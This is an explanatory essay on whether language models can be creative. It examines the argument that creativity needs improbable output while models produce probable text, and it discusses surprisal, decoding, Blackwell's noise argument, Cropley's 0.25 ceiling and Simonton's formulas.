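# Can generative AI be creative? The argument that creativity is improbable and language models produce the probable

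## What creativity means and how a language model writes

Generative AI is software that produces text, images, music or computer code in response to a request. The systems that write do so with a language model, a program that assigns a probability to every possible next word, or piece of a word, given the text so far. People use these systems for poems, stories, programming and scientific research, and philosophers, psychologists and computer scientists disagree about whether any of the output counts as creative. One argument for a negative answer turns on probability alone:

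1. Creative work is surprising as well as valuable.
2. What is surprising is improbable.
3. Language models produce the most probable text.
4. So language models cannot produce creative work.

Franceschelli and Musolesi (2023) came close to this reasoning in *On the Creativity of Large Language Models*. They argued that a model given the opening "I wrote a new poem this morning:" will continue with whatever is most likely to follow, which will resemble what others have written before. Novelty is then "small by design", and a model could produce something highly novel only by accident or in response to an unusual prompt, the text that a user supplies. But their conclusion is weaker than line 4, because they allowed language models some kinds of creativity and ruled out only the most radical kind, for models trained as those of the time were.

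People who resist the argument reject different premises. Some appeal to chance and deny premise 3, because a program that draws words at random from a model's probabilities will sometimes draw unlikely ones. Others object to the way premises 2 and 3 are combined. A text may be probable to a model that has learned a great deal but improbable to the person reading it. "Probable" then means different things in the two premises, so the conclusion does not follow, and what the model has learned could lead to ideas that no reader expected. Philosophers who tie creativity to intention can accept line 4 without relying on premises 2 and 3. They deny a stronger reading of premise 1, on which being surprising and valuable would be enough for creativity.

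### Definitions of creativity

Most psychologists hold that creativity requires originality and effectiveness. The product has to be new or unusual, and it has to be useful or fit the task. Mark Runco and Garrett Jaeger called this the standard definition in 2012. Philosophers usually call the second condition value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Creativity* (2023) notes that scholars often find the same idea in Immanuel Kant, who required works of genius to be exemplary as well as original, since "there can be original nonsense".

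The standard definition does not mention surprise, so premise 1 requires more than many psychologists do. However, explanations of novelty often include it. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science glosses novelty as how "uncommon, different, or surprising" a solution is, and the introductory psychology text *Thinking and Intelligence* explains originality by adding that the idea "must have a low probability". *Novelty or Surprise?* (Barto, Mirolli and Baldassarre, 2013) separates the two properties: detecting novelty means searching memory for an earlier encounter, while surprise requires an expectation that events then violate. An old friend who turns up unannounced is therefore surprising without being novel, and a stranger's telephone number is new to you but hardly surprising.

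The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton (2012), in *Taking the U.S. Patent Office Criteria Seriously*, argued for making surprise a separate condition for creativity. The Patent Office asks whether an invention is new, useful and nonobvious. Simonton turned these criteria into scores for novelty (N), utility (U) and surprise (S), each between 0 and 1, and defined creativity as their product, C = N × U × S. An aeroplane made of cinder blocks is highly original but cannot fly, and a wheel invented in the twenty-first century works very well but is not new. Adding the scores would rate both as very creative, but multiplying them gives zero because each invention scores zero on at least one criterion.

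The definition takes surprise from the examiner's test for obviousness, which refers to a person with "ordinary skill in the art". An idea that routine expertise can produce has S = 0, and so C = 0 even if N and U are both 1. Simonton's example is a pair of explanations for the Michelson–Morley experiment, which failed to find the effect that classical physics predicted from the earth's motion through the ether, the medium that physicists thought carried light. Hendrik Lorentz and George FitzGerald explained the failure within classical physics, while Albert Einstein's special relativity gave equivalent equations from principles that broke with it. Simonton treats the two accounts as equally new and useful but ranks Einstein's as more creative because it owed less to what every expert knew. They may not have been equally useful, given what physicists later built on relativity, and nobody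 has measured S for either. But if the definition is right, premise 1 holds in a strong form, because no amount of novelty and value can make up for a complete lack of surprise.

Research on computer creativity relies more on a definition from the philosopher Margaret Boden's *Creativity in a Nutshell*, which says a creative idea or object must be new, surprising and valuable. Boden distinguishes between ideas that are new to a person and ideas that are new to history. She imagines a twelve-year-old girl who has never read *Macbeth* and who compares the healing power of sleep to someone knitting up a ravelled sleeve. The idea is psychologically creative, or P-creative, because it is new to her, but it is not historically creative, or H-creative, because Shakespeare had it first. Every H-creative idea is also P-creative. Franceschelli and Musolesi suggest that the closest equivalent of P-novelty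 for a language model is a text absent from its training data, and since developers train these models on nearly everything available, such a text may well be historically new too.

Boden also classifies creativity by the kind of surprise it involves. Combinational creativity joins familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way, as when a physicist compares an atom to the solar system, or when cartoonists drew Ken Livingstone, a newt-loving mayor of London, with a newt's crest and tail. The surprise is statistical, like that of a 100-to-1 outsider winning the Derby. But improbability is not enough, because combining ideas at random would produce endless combinations, and people value only those in which they can find an intelligible link between the parts.

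Exploratory creativity takes place inside a conceptual space, Boden's term for a structured style of thought with its own rules, such as the limerick, chess or a branch of chemistry. Charles Dickens, for example, called Scrooge "a squeezing, wrenching, grasping, scraping, clutching, covetous old sinner". English grammar had always let writers put any number of adjectives before a noun, but readers are surprised to see that the familiar style allows a description like this.

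Transformational creativity changes the rules of the space so that previously impossible ideas become possible. Arnold Schoenberg dropped the rule that a piece of music must begin and end in its home key, and Nikolai Lobachevsky and other mathematicians dropped Euclid's fifth axiom, about parallel lines. The result looks impossible rather than unlikely to someone still thinking by the old rules.

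Premise 2 does not fit these cases equally well. Combinational surprise is surprise at something improbable. It is less clear that Dickens's readers were reacting to a low probability, and an idea that was inconceivable under the old rules had, in a sense, no probability until somebody changed the rules. Critics of language models still have their strongest case when it comes to transformational creativity. Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026), in *On the Creativity of AI Agents*, granted that systems built on language models already produce valuable, novel and surprising results, but placed the limit at transformational creativity because a probabilistic model of human language samples from within that language. Boden (2009), in *Computer Models of Creativity*, held that AI can model all three kinds of creativity, so computers as such do not face this limit. Boden gave the example of evolutionary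 programs that make random changes to their own rules while a person picks which of the resulting images to breed from. Boden considered whether a computer could "really" be creative to be a philosophical question with no clear answer.

Some philosophers would change premise 1. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Alison Hills and Alexander Bird reject the requirement that creative things be valuable. An elaborate torture device that kills its victims too quickly is no good even for torture, but it may still be creative. Berys Gaut adds a requirement of agency. A snowflake can be new and beautiful, but it is not creative because no agent made it. Paul and Stokes, in *Attributing Creativity*, also hold that something must be made by the right kind of process to be creative. Dropping the value requirement does little to help language models, because the argument from improbability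 relies on surprise. Adding agency changes the dispute much more, because no fact about a text's probability would then be enough to make its source creative.

### Surprise measured in bits

Premise 2 has an exact counterpart in information theory. The surprisal of an event with probability p is −log₂ p, measured in bits, so each halving of the probability adds one bit. A fair coin landing heads has a surprisal of 1 bit, ten heads in a row (probability 1/1024) have 10 bits, and a one-in-a-million event has about 20. Linguists apply the measure to words, using the probability of a word given its context. *Salience and Attention in Surprisal-Based Accounts of Language Processing* (Zarcone, van Schijndel and colleagues, 2016) reviews studies in which people read words with higher surprisal more slowly.

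Itti and Baldi proposed a different measure, Bayesian surprise, in *Bayesian Surprise Attracts Human Attention*. It measures how much an observation changes an observer's beliefs, as the distance between the probabilities the observer assigned to rival hypotheses before and after the observation. Static on a television screen has very high surprisal in every frame because nobody can predict the pixels, but its Bayesian surprise falls towards zero after the first moment because the viewer learns nothing more from it.

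Something like premise 2 holds for a given observer on either measure. With surprisal, it is true by definition. With Bayesian surprise, a little algebra shows that for any observation with a definite probability, the change in belief, counted in bits, cannot exceed the surprisal. An observation that the observer thought likely therefore cannot shift their beliefs very far. But an unlikely observation need not shift them far either, as the static shows. Both measures also depend on the observer. In *A Big Data Approach to Computational Creativity*, Varshney, Pinel and colleagues (2013) used Bayesian surprise to score the novelty of computer-generated recipes against the dishes that a given observer already knew, so the same recipe could be novel to one diner and ordinary to another.

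### From probabilities to text

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given "The cat sat on the ...", the model returns a probability for every token in its vocabulary rather than a single word, and the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose "mat" gets 1/2, "floor" 1/4, "piano" 1/1024 and "theorem" one in a million. Their surprisals are then 1 bit, 2 bits, 10 bits and about 20 bits.

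The probability of a longer text follows by multiplication:

p(x₁ … x_T) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × p(x₃ | x₁, x₂) × … × p(x_T | x₁ … x_T₋₁)

Here x₁ is the first token, T is the number of tokens, and the bar means "given". The probability of the cat sentence is the probability that a text opens with "The", times the probability of "cat" after "The", times the probability of "sat" after "The cat", and so on. Because surprisal is a logarithm, multiplying the tokens' probabilities means adding their surprisals. If a full stop follows "mat" with probability 1/2, the ending "mat." has probability 1/4 and a surprisal of 2 bits. If "lid" follows "piano" with probability 1/4, then "piano lid" has probability 1/4096 and a surprisal of 12 bits, 10 of them from "piano". Each token's probability depends on the tokens before it, so a whole run of text that was improbable can become likely after a single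 unlikely token.

The probabilities come from training on existing text, which for the largest models includes most of the web. At each position, the training program checks the probability the model gave to the token that actually comes next, then adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers inside it, to raise that probability a little. Statisticians call this maximising the likelihood of the training text, which is equivalent to lowering the text's average surprisal under the model's probabilities.

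Likelihood training pushes a model to match the proportions in its training text, including rare continuations, rather than always to give the most common answer. In a toy collection, "The cat sat on the" occurs 100 times, followed by "mat" 50 times, "floor" 25 times and "sofa" 25 times. A model that gives these words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4 has an average surprisal of 1.5 bits over the 100 cases. A model that gives "mat" 98% and the others 1% each averages about 3.3 bits, because each "floor" or "sofa" has a surprisal of 6.6 bits. Training therefore favours the first model. The critics are still partly right, because training rewards fidelity to what people have already written and, as Franceschelli and Musolesi observed in 2023, does not directly optimize for novelty, surprise or value.

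A program uses a decoding rule to choose each token from the list of probabilities. It can always take the most likely token, in which case the cat sits on the mat every time. It can also draw a token at random in proportion to the probabilities, in which case the cat ends up on the mat in about half of all runs and on the piano about once in a thousand. Many systems adjust the probabilities before the draw, either by discarding the least likely tokens or through a setting called temperature, which flattens or sharpens the probabilities. The program then adds the chosen token to the text and repeats the procedure. Whether the finished text is the most probable one, as in premise 3, therefore depends on the decoding rule as well as the model.

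A model that has had only this training is a base model. The assistants most people use have also had post-training. In the common method that Franceschelli and Musolesi describe, developers first train the model on answers that people wrote to sample questions. They then ask people to rank alternative answers and train a second model, the reward model, to predict those rankings. Finally, they adjust the language model so that the reward model scores its answers higher. Developers can also reward other properties, such as correctness.

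Post-training changes what a model's probabilities mean. In a base model, a probability of 1/2 for "mat" is an estimate of how often writers would put "mat" there. After post-training, it also reflects which answers earned rewards. If raters liked "mat", its probability could climb from 1/2 towards 1 while that of "piano" fell almost to zero. In 2023 Franceschelli and Musolesi counted this against the models, since close alignment with human-approved answers tends to make text less diverse. In 2026 they allowed that fine-tuning could instead push a model away from the human pattern.

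Many current systems, known as agents, run the same procedure in a loop. Franceschelli and Musolesi describe how the model writes a command, ordinary software executes it, and the result is added to the model's input before it predicts the next tokens. Each token still comes from a list of probabilities, but those probabilities can now depend on information that nobody had written down before, such as the result of a calculation the system has just run.

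## The case that predictable text is not creative and random text is only noise

Alan Blackwell, a computer scientist at the University of Cambridge, argued in *Coding or AI?* (2022) that a language model's text is not creative, whether the program always picks the most likely token or picks one by chance. He wrote the essay for a workshop on the psychology of programming, to persuade its members to build programming languages that artists can control rather than artificial intelligences that are supposed to create by themselves. His is the fullest statement of the argument from improbability because it deals with chance as well as prediction.

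### Blackwell's argument

Blackwell starts from information theory, the mathematics of communication that Claude Shannon published in 1948. A message carries information only if the receiver does not already know what it will contain. If you send a colleague the same email twice, the second copy uses as much data as the first but adds no information. It would be informative if you sent it to somebody else. Information in this sense is surprisal, so the amount depends on the receiver. Blackwell thinks people also call a machine creative because it surprises them. An expert who foresees every move of a Go program does not find it creative. Every move might surprise a beginner, but for Blackwell that only means the audience is "easily impressed".

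Blackwell's musical examples concern how much surprise people enjoy. Blues often follows a 12-bar pattern of chords, so a regular listener can guess the next note fairly well, and a good performer sometimes plays a different one. Blackwell also suggests an experiment at the piano. Wandering up and down the white keys, one note at a time, produces a tune in C major. A single black key pressed after a minute or so is a small surprise against that familiar background. Hitting white and black keys at random does not sound like a tune at all, although each note is harder to predict.

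Other random sequences have the same problem as random notes. A fair coin produces more information per toss than any other source with two outcomes, because nobody can do better than guess the next toss. Yet people find a long string of tosses uninteresting, and engineers call it noise. Blackwell concludes that creative surprise depends both on what the receiver expected and on there being "somebody who wants to tell us something". He therefore denies that a famous move by the Go program AlphaGo was very creative, although it surprised professional players.

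The predictive text on a phone offers the word most likely to come next, which is the least surprising and so, on Blackwell's account, the least creative. Nobody would want a phone that kept proposing words its owner did not mean. Large language models also predict likely text, but in whole sentences, and he argues that the results surprise only people who have not spent much time on the internet. A model trained on beautiful poetry would write more poetically than one trained on forum posts, but its output would still derive from its training data. To produce anything "genuinely unexpected by anybody", the system needs a random decision, which developers supply with a random number generator. Raising the temperature setting makes the system choose unlikely words more often.

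A random number generator has nothing to communicate, however. Blackwell compares its output to a Tarot reading. People can enjoy the performance, but the order of shuffled cards has no meaning in itself, however much they want to find one. The random part of a model's text is likewise "not a message from anywhere". His argument can be set out in four steps:

1. Text that is predictable from the training data carries no information, so it is not creative.
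2. Anything else in a model's output comes from a random number generator.
3. A random event is nobody's message, so it is noise, and noise is not creative.
4. So nothing in a model's output is creative.

Blackwell had tried this on his own writing by feeding ten years of his academic papers into a neural network. At a very low temperature, the model came close to plagiarism, repeating phrases he had often used. At higher temperatures, it wrote sentences that still resembled his but had odd twists or gaps in their logic. Some combined things he had written about in ways he had not thought of, and he concedes that these seemed like "creative opportunities".

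Blackwell gives the credit to the person who makes use of chance. John Cage composed music from random processes, and sculptors sometimes follow up a slip of the chisel. In each case the artist decides when to use chance and which results to keep. Musicians write code on stage in Sonic Pi, a music language that Sam Aaron created in Blackwell's research group. The first version had an ordinary random function. Its tunes soon became boring, and when a beautiful passage did come up, the musician couldn't get it back. Aaron changed the function so that it gives an unexpected result the first time and the same result whenever the musician asks again. Performers can now keep a passage they like and build on it.

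### The novelty ceiling

Later critics have mostly focused on prediction. Gallotta, Liapis and Yannakakis, in *Assistance, Not Usurpation*, describe language models as "selecting the most probable continuation of text" and add that post-training on human preferences makes their answers more conventional still. They conclude that the models face "an insurmountable novelty ceiling" because they cannot reliably generate the surprising, low-probability combinations found in genuine creative work. (PsyPost's *A mathematical ceiling limits generative AI to amateur-level creativity* covers David Cropley's attempt to calculate such a limit.) Much like Blackwell, they advise letting the model propose alternatives and leaving the choice to a person.

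The reasons Gallotta and colleagues give are too weak to support the word "insurmountable". Always selecting the most probable continuation is only one of several decoding rules, and a model that cannot reliably produce improbable combinations may still produce some. They also say that the sameness of models' writing comes from the models' architecture and is "not a tuning problem". But they hold training on human feedback partly responsible, and that is a form of tuning in which developers could reward something else.

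A creativity researcher who writes the newsletter Beautiful Minds asked Claude, Anthropic's model, for the most creative sentence it could write and got one about a woman who "kept her childhood in a jar of fireflies". The researcher then asked for the most creative sentence in human history and got a line about a lonely universe, which seemed even worse. The researcher concluded that asking for more originality had pulled the model closer to the average of what sounds profound, since AI "just isn't built for rarity". Two replies from one model cannot establish that, but they illustrate the kind of case in which Blackwell's first step is convincing, because the images that were probable for the model were ones this reader had met many times before.

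Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, applied the argument to science. Nolan (2025), in *AI is more likely to create a generation of 'yes-men on servers'*, reported Wolf's view that current systems were unlikely to make the discoveries some leading laboratories hoped for. His reason, given in Newsio's *Why current AI models won't make scientific breakthroughs* (2025), was that chatbots predict the most likely next word, whereas a scientist looks for something "surprisingly unlikely" that is nevertheless true. Requiring truth lets a critic dismiss chance without mentioning senders or messages, because random guesses are unlikely but hardly ever true. It also makes the claim easier to test. If Wolf was right about the method, and not just the models of 2025, systems built on next-word prediction should not find unexpected truths, and mathematicians can check whether they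 have.

*Next Token Prediction Is a Dead End for Creativity* (Olatunji and Sheppard, 2025) uses battle rap, a contest in which performers trade improvised insults, to argue that next-token models favour surface coherence over spontaneity and "improvisational risk", and cannot truly take part in an adversarial exchange. The paper proposes treating creativity as an interaction instead of a predicted output, so its objection is less about probability than about Blackwell's demand for somebody at the other end.

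The most careful evidence of a limit comes from Nagarajan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Roll the dice & look before you leap*. They designed small artificial tasks in which a program can count original answers exactly. One imitates jokes such as "What kind of shoes do spies wear? Sneakers." The punchline connects two otherwise unrelated words, so the joke's writer needs to have the connection in mind before starting. In the task, each "parent" symbol has a set of "children", and a valid answer is two children followed by the parent they share. The researchers trained models on a sample of valid answers, then scored each model by the fraction of its answers that were valid, absent from the sample and different from one another.

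Models trained to predict one token at a time scored lower, and repeated more of the training sample, than models trained to predict several tokens together. Nagarajan and colleagues attribute this to next-token training favouring local patterns over the plan that holds an answer together. They claim only that next-token models learn the tasks less well from the same data, not that they cannot learn them.

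This is a serious criticism of how the models learn, but it does not support the idea that probable text cannot be new. In these tasks every valid answer is equally probable, including those missing from the training sample. If the sample contained only a small share of the valid answers, a model that learned the probabilities perfectly would therefore give original answers most of the time. The next-token models fell short because they learned the probabilities imperfectly.

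### Whether predictable text can inform a reader

Blackwell's first step does not fit his own account of information. The receiver of a model's text is the reader, not the model. With predictive text on a phone, the model's predictions usually match the owner's expectations, because the owner already knows what they want to type. But a model's predictions can differ widely from a reader's expectations when the reader does not know what the text will say.

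*Next token prediction is a misleading term*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, gives the example of a detective story that is about to name the murderer. To predict the name well, a system has to make sense of all the clues. The essay denied that language models could do this, but the logical point holds for any predictor that can. Suppose the predictor gives the correct name a probability of 0.9, while a reader still suspects eight characters equally. The name then has a surprisal of about 0.15 bits for the predictor and 3 bits for the reader. The reader learns who the murderer is without any random number being involved.

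Shannon measured surprise relative to a particular reader. The Hedgehog Review (2023) describes a game in which he took a book from the shelf, hid the title and asked his wife Mary to guess a passage letter by letter. A letter she was sure of gave her almost no information, and the whole passage would have given none to someone who knew the book by heart.

Blackwell could reply that the surprised reader is like the beginner at Go. This is a good reply when a model repeats a passage the reader happens not to have seen, because the novelty then came from whoever wrote the passage. But his standard, "unexpected by anybody", goes beyond experienced readers. It replaces the actual receiver with an imaginary one who knows all the training data and can work out everything a model would make of it. Human work might fail that test too. An observer who knew everything Einstein had read, and could calculate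 what his brain would do with it, might have predicted relativity.

A theorem in classical information theory supports Blackwell's description of a language model as a channel whose output is a product of what people put in. It states that a deterministic process cannot add information to its input. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* that such results assume an observer with unlimited computing power. For any other observer, computation can create information. AlphaZero, for example, learned to play games better than any person from only the rules and a fairly simple learning algorithm, without studying human games. Mathematicians similarly derive new theorems from axioms they already had. An observer with unlimited computing power would have learned nothing from either.

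Finzi and colleagues divide the information in data into two parts, depending on what an observer with limited computing power can learn. Epiplexity is their name for the structure the observer can learn, and time-bounded entropy is the remainder, which looks random because the observer lacks the computing power to predict it. Their examples include Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to a few fixed rules. Shapes appear that move and interact in regular ways, although no rule describes them. An observer who cannot simulate the whole grid can still learn how these shapes behave and use that to predict what happens next.

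Text can therefore be new to its readers without being random, if it contains structure they had not worked out for themselves. This refutes the second step of the argument, which attributes everything unfamiliar to a random number generator. It does not show that any given model produces such text, or that the text is good, since epiplexity does not measure value.

### Why a random choice counts as noise

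The third step uses Shannon's word "noise" but changes its meaning. *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (Shannon, 1948) describes a source that produces a message, a channel that carries it, and noise that enters along the way. Any random process that produces a sequence of symbols from a finite set can be a source. One of Shannon's examples picked the letters A to E at random with fixed probabilities, and he called the result a "typical message". Another chose each word according to how often it follows the previous word in English, and its output included "attack on an English writer that the character of this". This second example was a very simple language model, and its random choices were not noise in Shannon's sense because they were part of the source.

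In *The Mathematical Theory of Communication* (Shannon and Weaver, 1949), the mathematician Warren Weaver described noise as additions that the source did not intend. Static on a telephone line is noise because it was not part of the caller's message. When a language model draws an unlikely word, there is no earlier, correct version of the sentence for the word to spoil. Weaver also warned against confusing information with meaning, since a meaningful message and pure nonsense can contain equal amounts of information. Blackwell therefore cannot use the theory to conclude that a word is meaningless just because chance selected it.

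Blackwell says a random message has no meaning "because there is no intention behind it". This is a claim about where text comes from, so probabilities cannot settle it. Suppose someone enciphers a letter using a strong pseudorandom number generator. Without the key, no efficient procedure can reliably tell the enciphered letter from a record of coin tosses. Yet the letter is still a message, unlike the coin tosses, because somebody meant something by it.

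The dullness of random strings can also be explained without mentioning intention. In *Surprise*, the philosopher Morton (2014) observed that it is unsurprising that unlikely things often occur, since a fair coin lands heads four times in a row one time in sixteen. A long string of tosses, like the static on a television screen, is extremely improbable, but there is nothing to learn from it. If noise is dull for this reason, the objection applies to coin tosses but not to most of what a language model writes, because once chance has selected an unlikely word, the model fits each later word to it.

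Nagarajan and colleagues showed that chance and structure can be combined. They trained models with a random string of symbols in front of each example, then generated answers by supplying a new random string and taking the most likely token at every step. The models still produced valid, original answers, and scored about as well as with ordinary temperature sampling, sometimes better. All the randomness was in the meaningless prefix, which affected which answer came out, while the training made that answer likely to be valid. Where the randomness enters does matter. Raghunathan said in a 2026 conference talk, *The Creative Limits of Next-token Prediction*, that temperature sampling makes text less coherent, which matches the gaps in logic that Blackwell saw in the imitations of his papers.

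Blackwell can still insist that nobody meant the result. But if creative text needs a sender who means it, then a model's most predictable sentence and its strangest one fail for the same reason, however much either surprises the reader. A critic who accepts that premise does not need information theory. Without that premise, the critic would have to show that everything a model writes is either familiar to its readers or too disordered to interest them, and the new combinations Blackwell found in his own experiment seem to have been neither.

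## Whether a language model must trade novelty against value

David Cropley, a professor of engineering innovation at the University of South Australia, has tried to show by arithmetic that a language model must trade novelty against value. He calculates that the model's creativity cannot exceed 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. If he is right, whatever a model writes will be familiar, unfit for its purpose, or middling in both respects, so critics can dispute its creativity without asking whether anybody meant the text.

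The *Journal of Creative Behavior* published the study on 11 November 2025, according to Live Science's *Will AI ever be more creative than humans?* The argument below comes from the University of South Australia's (2025) press statement announcing the result and from PsyPost's more detailed account of the reasoning.

### The ceiling of 0.25

Cropley starts from the standard definition and multiplies a score for effectiveness by a score for novelty. PsyPost illustrates the problem with the sentence "The cat sat on the ...". "Mat" fits, but everyone expects it. "Red wrench" and "growling cloud" are unexpected, but they make little sense. Cropley treats this as a general fact about language models: the more probable a token is, the more effective and the less novel it is. In the simplest version, a token with probability p has effectiveness p and novelty 1 − p, so that

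creativity = p × (1 − p) = 1/4 − (p − 1/2)²

A square is never negative, so the score is at most 1/4, and it reaches 1/4 only when p is 1/2. Tokens with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1 both score 0.09.

Cropley interpreted his limit of 0.25 using the "Four C" model, which psychologists use to sort creativity into levels. Mini-c is personal interpretation, little-c is everyday amateur work, Pro-c is professional work and Big-C is the work of legendary figures. After comparing the limit with data on human performance, he placed it at the border between little-c and Pro-c. He concluded that a language model is "capped at the level of an average human" and that expert creativity would require a new architecture. He also said that about 60% of people are below average in creativity, which in his view explains why so many of them find ChatGPT creative.

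A score of 0.25 does not by itself put a model on the border between little-c and Pro-c. If the four levels divided the scale equally, 0.25 would fall one level lower, between mini-c and little-c. Simonton, whose 2012 definition also multiplies scores between 0 and 1, guessed that most ideas of any importance would score between 0.25 and 0.75. Comparing a model's 0.25 with a person's score would require scoring both by the same formula, and data on human creativity usually come from tests and judges, not from word probabilities.

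### What the formula assumes

The algebra behind the ceiling is correct, although Iliya Rybchin, an AI consultant whom Live Science interviewed, dismissed the ceiling as a mathematical error. The use of p for value and 1 − p for novelty is doubtful.

A base model's probability for a word estimates how often writers would put it there, which is different from how well it serves the reader. In an old puzzle, a bat and a ball cost £1.10 together, and the bat costs £1 more than the ball. The ball costs five pence, but many people answer ten. If 70% of the answers in a model's training text are ten and 30% are five, a model that has learned these proportions gives the wrong answer a probability of 0.7. The formula therefore gives the wrong answer a higher score for effectiveness. It also gives both answers the same score for creativity, since 0.7 × 0.3 equals 0.3 × 0.7.

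Post-training can make probability a better measure of value. If developers reward correct answers, the probability of "five" may rise towards 1. But p then no longer measures how common the answer is in human writing, so 1 − p is a poor measure of its novelty. Cropley's argument depends on p measuring value and 1 − p measuring novelty at the same time.

Franceschelli and Musolesi (2025), in *Thinking Outside the (Gray) Box*, measured originality and value with different probabilities. Their originality score is the surprisal of the text given the request, −log p(text | request). Their value score is log p(request | text), which is high when the request is easy to infer from the text. If someone asks for a sonnet and gets one about a tax return, the text is improbable given the request, but the request is easy to infer from the text, so it scores well on both. To estimate value, they add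 a question such as "How would you describe this text?" after the poem and check how probable the original request is as a continuation. They also used the score as a reward in training and found that it could improve both quality and diversity in poetry and mathematical problem solving.

A dull sonnet is as recognisable as a good one, so their measure captures fitness for the task more than artistic merit. But Cropley's effectiveness is also fitness for purpose, and an improbable text need not score badly on value understood that way.

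The peak is 0.25 because novelty is defined as 1 − p. By that measure, a one-in-a-thousand word has a novelty of 0.999 and a one-in-a-million word 0.999999, a negligible difference, although their surprisals are about 10 and 20 bits. If surprisal replaces 1 − p, the product becomes p × (−log₂ p), which peaks at about 0.53 when p is about 0.37. PsyPost notes that Cropley's straight-line relation is an approximation to more complex ideas in information theory. The approximation would be reasonable if the conclusion didn't depend on it, but using surprisal changes both the maximum and the probability of the word that reaches it.

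They also lead to an odd ranking. If "mat" had a probability of exactly 1/2, it would get the formula's highest possible score, even though it is the most hackneyed ending.

Scoring whole works makes the problem worse. Suppose a text has a thousand tokens, each with probability 1/2 given the tokens before it. Every token gets the maximum score of 0.25. The text as a whole has a probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 10³⁰¹, and if that is its effectiveness, its creativity is practically zero. For the whole text to score 0.25, its joint probability would have to be 1/2, which requires an average token probability of about 0.9993. A model drawing from its own probabilities would then write the same thousand tokens half the time, which is close to recitation.

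Averaging the token scores avoids this result but ignores how the parts of a work fit together. "The cat sat on the growling cloud" is nonsense on its own, but could be a good opening for a children's story about the weather. Whether it is good depends on the rest of the story, and the model assigns "growling" a probability before the rest is written.

The formula also applies to words from any source, including human authors. In Shannon's guessing game, Mary Shannon in effect assigned probabilities to a human author's letters. Anyone could do the same for the words of *Hamlet*, and since p(1 − p) is at most 1/4 for every p, Shakespeare's words would have the same maximum score as a chatbot's. Neither a new architecture nor a different temperature setting could raise that limit, though PsyPost suggests that temperature might shift it slightly. Cropley exempts the best human creators from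 the limit because they can combine extreme novelty with extreme effectiveness. He thus scores people on two separate qualities but models on probability alone, with p as effectiveness and 1 − p as novelty.

A related argument is stronger. A novelist can write an unlikely sentence and then judge whether it works. If a language model could judge what fits only by likelihood, it could not tell which unlikely sentences were good, and its novel sentences would usually be bad. That would be a weakness that human writers need not share. But whether a particular system has it depends on how quickly quality falls as novelty rises, which has to be measured. The argument also sets no upper limit on creativity, because even a system whose unusual sentences are usually bad can produce a good one.

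### Simonton's formula

Simonton (2021), in *Scientific Creativity*, offered a formula that keeps improbability as a part of creativity without letting it determine value:

c = (1 − p) × u × (1 − v)

Here p is the idea's initial probability, which is near 1 if the idea comes to mind at once and near 0 if it does not come up in the first attempt at the problem. The idea's final utility, u, ranges from useless to meeting every requirement. The creator's prior knowledge of that utility, v, ranges from complete ignorance through an educated guess to justified certainty. Originality is then 1 − p and surprise is 1 − v, so the formula defines more precisely two of the three scores that Simonton multiplied in 2012.

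An idea with p = 0.01, u = 0.9 and v = 0.1 scores 0.99 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 0.80. Simonton's own example is a hunch with p = 0.2, u = 0.8 and v = 0.5, which scores 0.32. Both are above Cropley's limit. The table compares them with two uncreative ideas and lists p(1 − p) for each.

| Idea | p | u | v | Simonton's score | p(1 − p) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An expert's routine solution | 0.99 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.001 | 0.01 |
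| A useless daydream | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.009 | 0.01 |
| A fairly good hunch | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| An unlikely idea that works | 0.01 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.80 | 0.01 |

Cropley's product gives the routine solution, the daydream and the breakthrough the same score. It has no term for whether an idea works, which is the main difference between the daydream and the breakthrough.

Only v distinguishes a creative idea from a useful one that someone ignores out of prejudice. A scientist might know that a method would solve a problem but never consider using it because of a prejudice against the people who invented it. The method has a low p and a high u, just like a creative idea, but its v is high. Simonton calls this irrational suppression. Tsao, Ting and Johnson (2019) developed the same thought by defining a creative outcome as utility multiplied by learning, where learning is the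 change in beliefs about an idea's utility once people have tried it. They call the result "implausible utility". People learn a great deal when an idea that everyone expected to fail succeeds.

Simonton wrote about scientists, and all three quantities describe the problem as it looks to the person solving it. Applying the formula to a language model takes some interpretation, especially for v, since it is unclear what would count as a model knowing in advance that an idea will work. The term p is easier to apply because it is the idea's probability at the outset, whereas the probability in Cropley's formula is that of a token at the moment of writing. For example, an approach to a proof might have a probability of 0.01 when a model receives the problem, then 0.9 after the model has written two pages ruling out the usual approaches. The approach is predictable by the time the model writes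 it down, but Simonton's formula would still use 0.01.

So the formula supports the critics' premise that creative ideas are improbable. For fixed u and v, creativity is greatest when p is zero, as long as the idea has some use and that use was not fully known. But the formula does not support the inference that improbable ideas are worthless.

Creative work is wasteful if nobody knows in advance whether an idea will work, because most such ideas will fail and somebody has to test them. Simonton expects the most common score among all the ideas a person generates to be zero, with a few scores very high. A scientist who wants more good ideas therefore has to put up with more bad ones. Even if the average idea is poor, that does not limit how good the best can be.

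### Limits that apply to people as well

Lav Varshney, the engineer who led the work on IBM's recipe-inventing program Chef Watson, has studied the trade-off with more careful mathematics. *Mathematical limit theorems for computational creativity* (2019) defines quality as a separate function instead of a probability, and novelty as Bayesian surprise. A new work's novelty is how far adding it shifts the distribution of works in the "inspiration set", the collection of earlier works in the field.

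If a cook has a repertoire of ten dishes, each makes up 1/10 of it. Adding an entirely new dish reduces each old dish's share to 1/11, and the distance between the old and new distributions is log₂(11/10), or about 0.14 bits. If the repertoire had a thousand dishes, the distance would be only log₂(1001/1000), or about 0.0014 bits. Novelty is harder to achieve in a mature field, and Varshney found that the limit depends directly on a field's maturity.

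The limit resembles a standard curve in information theory, which gives the most information a channel can carry for a given average use of a resource, such as transmitter power. Varshney replaces information with novelty and the resource with quality. Beyond a certain point, a creator who requires higher quality must accept less novelty on average. The theorems also cover audiences whose members know different things and creators who must estimate quality from samples.

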